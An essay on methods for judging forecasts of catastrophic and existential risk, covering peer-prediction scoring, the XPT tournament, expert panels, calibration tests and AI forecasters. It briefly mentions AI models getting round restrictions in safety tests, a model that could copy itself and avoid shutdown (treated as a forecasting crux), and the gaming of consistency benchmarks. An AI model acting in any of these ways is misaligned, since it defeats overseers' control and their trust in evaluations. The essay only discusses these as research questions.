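The largest practical benefit of intersubjective scoring may be quick feedback. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) tested this with 891 online workers, who answered 18 questions on sports, politics, the economy and entertainment over a week in October 2018.

One experiment used a rule that rewards people for agreeing with someone else on the same question and subtracts points if their answers to different questions agree. Someone who gives the same answer to everything gains nothing on average, because her answers agree equally often in both comparisons. One group of workers was paid for the accuracy of their forecasts after the week ended, a second was paid daily based on other people's forecasts, and a third received a mixture of the two. A fourth group was paid for accuracy but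 also learned each day how they ranked on the agreement score.

| Payment and feedback | Workers | Average final score | Score of combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 207 | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Daily agreement only | 220 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy, with daily rank | 238 | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Accuracy and daily agreement | 226 | 0.717 | 0.851 |

(The scores are one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The last column uses one of the eight methods they tried for combining forecasts.)

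Daily payments made people return more often and revise their forecasts more, but average scores barely differed, and the combined forecasts showed no statistically significant difference. For some types of question and methods of combining forecasts, the groups with daily payments did significantly worse. Mandal and colleagues suggest that the payments encouraged unnecessary changes on easy questions. They recommend showing people their rank because it should help in longer contests. That seems optimistic, because people who saw their rank returned less often than those paid only for accuracy, and made more revisions only among the 75 most active users in each group.

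The rule would also work poorly for forecasts of catastrophes. It sorted forecasts into ten equal bins, so 0.1% and 5% counted as the same answer. Even with finer bins, it would not distinguish someone who honestly thinks ten different catastrophes each have a 0.1% chance from someone who typed 0.1% ten times without thinking.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. Mandal and colleagues cite one in which peer-based payments produced forecasts about as accurate as a prediction market's, and another in which a small group colluded when the organiser questioned them repeatedly. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. Experts on catastrophic risk are a small community and may well take part in several of the same surveys, so collusion is a realistic concern.

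### Two camps and one median

All these methods become much less reliable when the forecasters belong to opposing camps. Suppose the other group has 11 members, each of whom holds A's view (0.1%) or B's view (20%). A knows the group will split 6 to 5 but thinks either side is equally likely to have the majority. She therefore thinks the median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, and her best report is the average, 10.05%.

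If she reports about 10%, her penalty is 0.0099 whichever side has the majority. Reporting her real belief would give her a penalty of zero half the time and 0.0396 the other half, for an expected penalty of 0.0198. She therefore halves her expected penalty by reporting a probability 100 times as high as her real belief. B faces the same choice and also does best by reporting about 10%.

The organiser would then see A and B agree on a probability that neither believes. If everyone in both groups reasons this way, every median will be 10%, everyone will score almost perfectly, and nobody will have a reason to change their answer. A reader could easily mistake these matching answers for a consensus.

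The result also depends heavily on who was recruited. If everyone knows that A's side has seven of the 11 seats and expects the members to report honestly, B does best by reporting 0.1%. Replacing three of A's allies with B's would change everyone's best report to 20%. How the organiser measures distance matters too. With squared distance on a logarithmic scale, the best report when the majority is uncertain is the geometric mean, 1.4%. With absolute distance, every report from 0.1% to 20% has the same expected penalty.

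A self-resolving market has the same problem. If the experts don't change their minds when they see each other's reports, and the last forecaster is equally likely to come from either camp, the expected final report is again about 10%.

The proofs avoid this by assuming a common prior. But that assumption is hard to defend here because of a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976, on which Srinivasan and colleagues build. Under the theorem, two rational people must have equal probabilities if they have a common prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. If A and B have openly discussed their numbers and still disagree by a factor of 200, they don't have a common prior, or at least one of them doubts that the other is responding rationally to the evidence. Either way, A has no reason to expect B's camp to arrive at her number.

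Karger and colleagues describe a variation that works better when forecasters are split into opposing camps. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China in 2021 and proposed that good forecasters should be able to predict what each school would say. An organiser could similarly ask A and B to predict each camp's median separately. Their best answers would be 0.1% and 20%, so the disagreement would remain visible. The scores would show whether A understands B's position but give neither expert an incentive to report their own belief accurately.

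### Errors that everyone shares

Forecasters who trust each other completely can still all be wrong, and reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error they all share equally. It penalizes a forecast q by (q − m)², where m is the forecast it is compared with. If every forecast is too low by the same amount c, correcting them all gives ((q + c) − (m + c))², which is the same penalty.

Scoring forecasters on their agreement with one another also discourages anyone who discovers a shared error from correcting it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this but expects to be paid for agreeing with others may still say Florida. Similarly, if everyone gives a pathogen a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a virologist finds good evidence for 5%, she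 would be penalised for saying so.

People may also agree more about superficial features than about what matters. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, graders judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its style 90% of the time and its length every time. Two graders will therefore agree about quality 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), style 82% of the time and length every time. If the organiser pays them for agreement, they earn the most by grading length. Forecasters of catastrophes could similarly repeat the best-known published estimate instead of working through the risk themselves.

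Kong and Schoenebeck's solution is to ask people for their own answer and for what less informed people would say. They assume that experts know what novices believe, but not the reverse. Someone who says "Maine, but most people will say Florida" shows that she knows the common mistake. The method gives larger rewards for information that is harder to obtain.

This method is promising for questions where people agree on who knows more, but A and B wouldn't agree on that. A may think that B has been carried away by frightening stories, and B may think that A has never studied the technology properly. Each might predict the other's answer perfectly and still regard it as a novice's mistake.

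### Predicting other people's forecasts in the XPT

The XPT's organisers also asked participants to predict what other participants would say, and scored those predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, among both superforecasters and experts, people who predicted others more accurately tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

One explanation is that people who understand other forecasters well also judge evidence well, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. But the result could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median estimate of some risk is 1%, and each person's prediction of that median falls halfway between it and their own estimate on a logarithmic scale. Someone who believes the risk is 0.5% will predict a median of 0.7%, and someone who believes it is 10% will predict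 3.2%. The second person gets a much worse score because her own estimate is further from the median. If the median had been 10%, the same tendency would have made the more worried forecasters look more perceptive.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing people whose own forecasts are above or below the median by the same factor, such as 10% and 0.1% when the median is 1%. If those with the lower forecasts still predicted the group better, a tendency to assume that others think as they do would be a weaker explanation. That would suggest they understood the other forecasters better, though it wouldn't show that they were right about the risk.

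## Judging forecasters by near-term results and by consistency

People who predict each other's forecasts well can still be wrong about the world, so outcomes are a better test where they exist. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI progress, clean energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The organisers could then check for the first time whether the people who feared catastrophe were better forecasters.

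### Thirty-eight resolved questions

Forecasters in the XPT predicted probabilities, dates and amounts, and an error of $3 in the price of hydrogen can't sensibly be averaged with an error of 10 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* therefore compares accuracy in standard deviations, a unit based on how much forecasters' accuracy varies. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

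The two groups made different mistakes, though. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
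| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each result alone is only 2 to 4 times as likely under the experts' probabilities.

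The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on all of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

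Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change forecast gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so it will score better than both Expert A and Expert B in every year without one, then receive an infinite log penalty the first time one happens. Its good record on these 38 questions is therefore no reason to trust its forecasts for 2100.

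### Whether accurate forecasters worry more or less

For every risk the institute examined, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate participants did not mostly give low probabilities of extinction, which would have supported A, and their forecasts don't support B either.

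The result doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose participants' scores on two different sets of 38 questions would have a correlation of only 0.4. Noise would then shrink a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk to about 0.2 × √0.4, or 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study would miss this one more often than not, and even more often if some people skipped questions.

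The participants were also a selected group of proven superforecasters and subject experts, so their accuracy varied less than the public's would, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The questions may also have measured the wrong skill. Someone who always expects slow change will forecast three years of energy prices well, whether or not she can recognise the rare occasions when change is sudden.

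A larger sample of questions would reduce the noise but would not help with this last problem. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

### Early results from an expert panel on AI

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) produces evidence more often, having surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. For example, if each expert's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points and their central forecasts also have a standard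 deviation of 10, the total standard deviation is about 14. This much disagreement is useful to an evaluator because outcomes can separate forecasters only if their forecasts differ.

The first results again suggest that the panel was too cautious about AI benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That is only five correct answers out of 15. According to a comment on the institute's post, earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, although none had solved more than one. Still, the question was about the best score, so the forecast was too low even if luck played a part.

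In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that an AI system could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

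Forecasters have overestimated AI progress too. Many expected scores near 90% in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, partly because scores usually climb quickly once a test is partly solved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the result nearer 80%. Adding some progress to whatever experts predict is therefore not a reliable correction, although it would have worked on most of the tests described here.

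### Cooke's classical model

An organiser who can't wait for a long record can give experts questions whose answers only the organiser knows. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Risk analysts call it the classical model and have used it for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

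Each expert answers a set of "seed questions" from the field by giving a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser then counts how many true answers fall into each interval and calculates two scores.

1. The calibration score starts from D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers in interval i and pᵢ is the probability the expert gave it. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher is better.
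2. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ), averaged over the questions. Here bᵢ is the share of a wide background range that interval i covers, so narrow ranges score higher.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. Cooke showed that, with the cutoff, this weight behaves like a strictly proper scoring rule when there are many seed questions.

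Three virologists, Farah, Greta and Hugo, each answer 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person's 90% ranges always cover the same share of the background range and sit in the middle of it. The cutoff is 0.05.

| | Farah | Greta | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Share of background covered by 90% range | 40% | 70% | 10% |
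| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Hugo gives the narrowest ranges, but half the answers fall outside them, so he gets no weight. Greta's ranges contain every answer, which counts slightly against her calibration, and they are too wide to be informative. Farah therefore gets nearly all the weight.

These weights are unstable because there are so few questions. If one of Farah's answers had landed in the lowest interval instead of the third, her calibration score would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.27. The test also covers nothing further into the tails than the 5% quantile. Testing an expert's 0.1% quantile would require thousands of seed questions.

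### Which seed questions could say anything about a catastrophe

A seed question helps to decide between forecasters A and B only if their views of the catastrophe lead them to different answers. Whether benchmark questions meet this condition depends on what A and B disagree about.

Suppose A and B both split the risk from AI into two parts. A gives a 50% chance that very advanced AI will exist by 2100 and a 0.2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.1%. B gives 80% and 25%, for a total of 20%. If A accepted B's 80% after a run of surprising benchmark results, her forecast would rise to only 0.16%. If she accepted his 25% instead, it would rise to 12.5%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and forecasts of benchmark results do little to resolve it.

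Better seed questions would be about steps on the way to harm. An organiser could ask how often AI models get round restrictions in safety tests, how quickly companies withdraw a product after a serious accident, or how much a model improves a novice's laboratory work. The randomised laboratory trial described earlier is a good example. A may still object that people will be much more careful with a technology that could kill millions than with one that makes embarrassing mistakes, so she and B should agree in advance on what a result would mean.

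Experts could also be tested on historical questions, such as how many laboratory accidents infected staff in a given decade or how many dams of a certain type failed. Good answers would show that an expert can judge the frequency of rare events, but not that the record of dam failures is a guide to the risk from engineered pathogens. An organiser who weighted experts by their answers would be using a real measure of skill, but would still have to decide how relevant that skill was to the forecasts.

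### A shorter test of forecasting ability

It takes around 100 separate questions to tell a consistently good forecaster from a lucky one, according to the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project. The project needed nine months to collect records that long. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have developed a Forecasting Proficiency Test that organisers can give much more quickly.

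The test combines some real forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve, with tasks that have immediate answers. In these tasks, people continue number patterns, reason about probabilities and revise estimates when they get new evidence. One task checks whether they treat 9 in 100 as a larger chance than 1 in 10 because nine is larger than one. Such mistakes matter when a survey asks for a probability as "1 in N".

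The full test predicts over 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere (a correlation of about 0.77), and the cognitive tasks alone predict about 40% (a correlation of about 0.63). The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so it would be more useful for removing careless answers from a survey than for deciding between A and B, who could both get excellent marks and still disagree.

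### Checks that need no outcome

An organiser can check a set of forecasts for contradictions on the day they arrive. If mutually exclusive outcomes cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%. The chance of an event by 2100 can't be lower than its chance by 2050, and extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe if the definition of catastrophe includes extinction.

Mina answers six questions about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The first four are about which of three causes, if any, will produce the first such catastrophe by 2100.

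| Question | Mina's answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes the first catastrophe | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes it | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons cause it | 4% |
| None of the three causes a catastrophe | 94% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 4% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 3.5% |

The first four answers add up to 106%, although exactly one of those outcomes will happen. If Mina treated them as fair prices for contracts that each pay $1 if their outcome happens, she would pay $1.06 for the set and be certain to get back $1. The last two answers also contradict each other, because every catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100.

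Mina could make her first four answers add up to 100% by subtracting 1.5 percentage points from each, giving 1.5%, 3.5%, 2.5% and 92.5%. This would lower the sum of her four squared errors by 0.0009 whatever happened. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by one that gets a better Brier score whatever happens. But subtracting 1.5 points halves her estimate for AI, while dividing each answer by 1.06 would leave it at 2.8%. The check shows that at least one number is wrong but not which one, so the organiser should send the answers back to Mina instead of correcting them for her.

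Coherent forecasts can also be worth questioning. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. These figures don't contradict each other, but they imply that the average yearly risk is about 24 times as high after 2030 as before. A forecaster may well believe that, and the organiser can ask her to explain the increase.

Passing every consistency check is no evidence that a forecast is right. A's 0.1% and B's 20% are both coherent if A gives 99.9% and B gives 80% to no catastrophe. Coherence requires only that a person's numbers fit together, and they can fit together perfectly even if they are based on false beliefs about the world. Forecasters can also learn to pass without thinking about the subject. For example, a program that assigns 50% to everything will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.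 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) mentions a benchmark that grades AI forecasters on consistency before any question resolves, and notes that such methods can be gamed.

### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it today. Today's forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts she might make later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

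The direction of the next change may still be easy to guess. If B thinks the risk is constant each year, he sees a 98.8% chance of four quiet years, after which he would lower his forecast to 19%, and a 1.2% chance of a catastrophe, which would raise it to 100%. The average is 0.988 × 19% + 1.2%, or 20%, which is his current forecast. An organiser would be wrong to accuse him of bias just because his forecast nearly always falls.

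Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a stronger test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes in a forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For someone who updates correctly,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

To see why, let p be the present forecast and p′ the next one. Because the average of p′ is p, the expected value of (p′ − p)² is E[p′²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² − E[p′] + E[p′²], which simplifies to the same expression. Adding up the steps gives the result for the whole period.

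B's forecast of 20% has an initial uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so his total movement should average no more than 0.16 until the question resolves. Suppose he switches between 20% and 30% every month for two years as the news gets worse and better. Each switch adds 0.01, for a total of 0.24, and he finishes as uncertain as he began. This suggests he is overreacting. One such record is weak evidence, because a forecaster who updates perfectly can also move this much in an eventful two years. Augenblick and Rabin's result is about averages, so the test works best on many forecasts about unrelated events.

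A related result is more useful for very small probabilities. If A updates correctly, the chance that her 0.1% forecast will ever rise to 5% or more is at most 0.1/5, or 2%. If many experts' forecasts rose this much, an organiser would suspect that the original forecasts were too low, but would have to allow for the experts all reading the same news.

LEAP has begun to collect the necessary data. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision could be a proper response to surprising news. But if the superforecasters' average keeps rising towards the experts',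 the revisions will have become predictable, and the superforecasters should have raised their estimates sooner.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Calibration is easier to fake than it looks. Tom, who gave every event a 35% chance, was perfectly calibrated because he happened to know the overall rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra prove that a forecaster can be close to perfectly calibrated in the long run without knowing even that rate or learning anything else about the events, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make her forecasts look bad.

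In a simple version of the method, which Foster published later, the forecaster looks only at her own record. Suppose the event has happened four more times than it should have when she said 30%, and six fewer times than it should have when she said 40%. Her 30% forecasts have been too low and her 40% forecasts too high. She now picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the errors, so she chooses 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4.

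If the event happens, the error at 30% may get worse or the error at 40% may shrink. If it doesn't, the reverse is true. She chose the probabilities so that these effects nearly cancel, whichever outcome the opponent picks. Over thousands of rounds, her errors grow more slowly than the number of forecasts, so the share of events that happen at each stated probability ends up close to that probability. She has to choose at random because an opponent who knew her forecast in advance could make the event happen whenever she said less than 50% and prevent it whenever she said more.

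Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs a long series of questions with an answer after each one, so nobody could use the method to forecast a catastrophe by 2100. The result still shows why a good calibration graph or a certificate from a calibration course doesn't establish that a forecaster understands the subject. An organiser reviewing a track record should also look at discrimination, and at whether the forecaster beats simple methods such as the no-change forecast. The XPT's participants had trouble beating such methods.

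### How far ahead people have forecast well

Forecasts for 2100 would be easier to trust if earlier long-range forecasts had turned out well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence from forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could use. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Others were clear, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

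Even the clear forecasts rarely included probabilities. They could also seldom be compared with forecasts from a simple method, so a good record might only reflect easy questions. Muehlhauser could conclude only that the old exercises can't show whether long-range forecasting works.

Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to a proper test of long-range forecasting. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, but Tetlock's earlier study of experts, published in 2005, included questions with horizons of up to 25 years. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had expected from the claim, for which the study is often cited, that it falls to chance after five years. Few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when the study was published.

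Over short periods, skilled forecasters can predict further ahead than ordinary ones. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is a little over 1% of the time from 2026 to 2100.

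In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in which experts judged how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the time span grew.

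This is the most encouraging evidence for asking domain experts about distant risks, since both kinds of event were rare. An organiser can apply it by checking whether specialists have an advantage on short-term questions before relying on them for long-term ones. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the short term, so this check gives no general reason to prefer the experts' forecasts for 2100. Also, several countries have acquired nuclear weapons, whereas A and B are forecasting something that has never happened.

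### What AI forecasters have added

AI systems can now make more forecasts in a week than a superforecaster makes in a career, and their average accuracy is close to that of the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means their scores are statistically indistinguishable. That September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time.

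*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. A team of all 274 systems finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the choice of systems still matters.

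These averages show very little about how well a system forecasts one-in-a-thousand risks, because it could exaggerate every remote risk tenfold and still match the superforecasters overall. Short-term questions also dominate the results so far. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this point, and the limitation is real, although the company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. AI systems have also had trouble with conditional questions, which are important for forecasting catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

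Human forecasts can generally match how often events happen and still be systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis that found this pattern in about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms.

AI systems could make it practical to test forecasts of very unlikely events. A system restricted to information from before a certain date can forecast events whose outcomes are now known, so building a record of 3,000 forecasts at 0.1% would take days instead of 30 years. The testers would have to find 3,000 unrelated events that unlikely and make sure that no later information had leaked into the system. Passing would show that the system's 0.1% forecasts could be trusted for the kinds of event tested, such as a minister resigning within the week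 or a river passing a record level, but not necessarily for technological catastrophes.

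## Handling experts who disagree by a factor of a hundred

Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give very different probabilities for the same event. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible hazards occur. Vera gives every hazard a 1% chance. Ken gives 10% to 100 of them, including the ten that occur, and 0% to the other 900. Both are calibrated, yet they differ tenfold on each of those 100 hazards. Ken has the better Brier score, 0.0090 against 0.0099, because his forecasts better separate the hazards that occur from those that don't.

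Experts A and B could both be well calibrated and still disagree by a factor of a hundred. If 10 of 10,000 hazards occur, a forecaster who gives every hazard 0.1% is calibrated, and so is one who gives 20% to 50 hazards that include those ten and 0% to the rest. The second forecaster, whose number is higher for those 50, knows more. But A, who gives the lower number, could also be the one who knows more. B might give 20% to each of 100 technologies, of which 20 turn out to be deadly, while A has correctly recognised that the technology they disagree about is safe. An organiser couldn't tell which case applied from the experts' calibration records, even if both records were perfect.

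### Four months of argument in the XPT

If one expert knows something that the other doesn't, discussion might bring them together. The XPT tested this from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two numbers, but Williams and the institute's post on biological risks both give 89 superforecasters.) As *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains, the tournament had four stages:

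1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They then revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded things other than extinction forecasts, so participants had little financial reason to distort those forecasts.

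The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
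| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Most of the disagreement about extinction from AI concerns whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing the medians suggests that the superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and the experts 25%, which is a fairly small difference. (This is only a rough guide, since these are medians.)

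Discussion changed little. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change, because it is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and the forecasters had spent months on the same teams. News about AI safety may also have reassured the experts.

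Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and wanted to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

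### Eight weeks on a single question

The institute's next study addressed several of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy.

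The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

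| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said it was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about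 5%. Whether major powers would go to war was another important crux for the concerned participants, perhaps because they expected a war to speed up investment in AI. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities mattered less than people often assume.

A little algebra shows what a better crux would need. Suppose A and B give a warning event probabilities P_A and P_B, and B would forecast b₁ if it happened and b₀ if it didn't. B's present forecast is P_B·b₁ + (1 − P_B)·b₀. Using her own probability for the event, A expects him to end up at P_A·b₁ + (1 − P_A)·b₀. The difference between these is the change that A expects in B's forecast:

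(P_A − P_B)(b₁ − b₀)

A can therefore expect B's forecast to change only if they disagree about how likely the event is and B's forecast depends on whether it happens. Suppose A gives the sceptics' answers to the METR question, while B gives the event a 50% chance and would move from 20% to 25% if it happened and to 15% if it didn't. A expects B's forecast to fall by 4.9 percentage points, and B expects A's to rise by about 0.45. If the event happens, the gap between them widens from 20 points to 24, but the ratio of B's forecast to A's falls from 200 to 25.

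A single question can sometimes close a large gap, although the institute suggests this is unlikely because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less. If B's whole 20% depended on an event in 2028 that he thought certain and A thought impossible, finding out whether it happened would settle the matter. The failure to find such a question suggests that these participants disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030.

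Their answers about the long run support this. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants said 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

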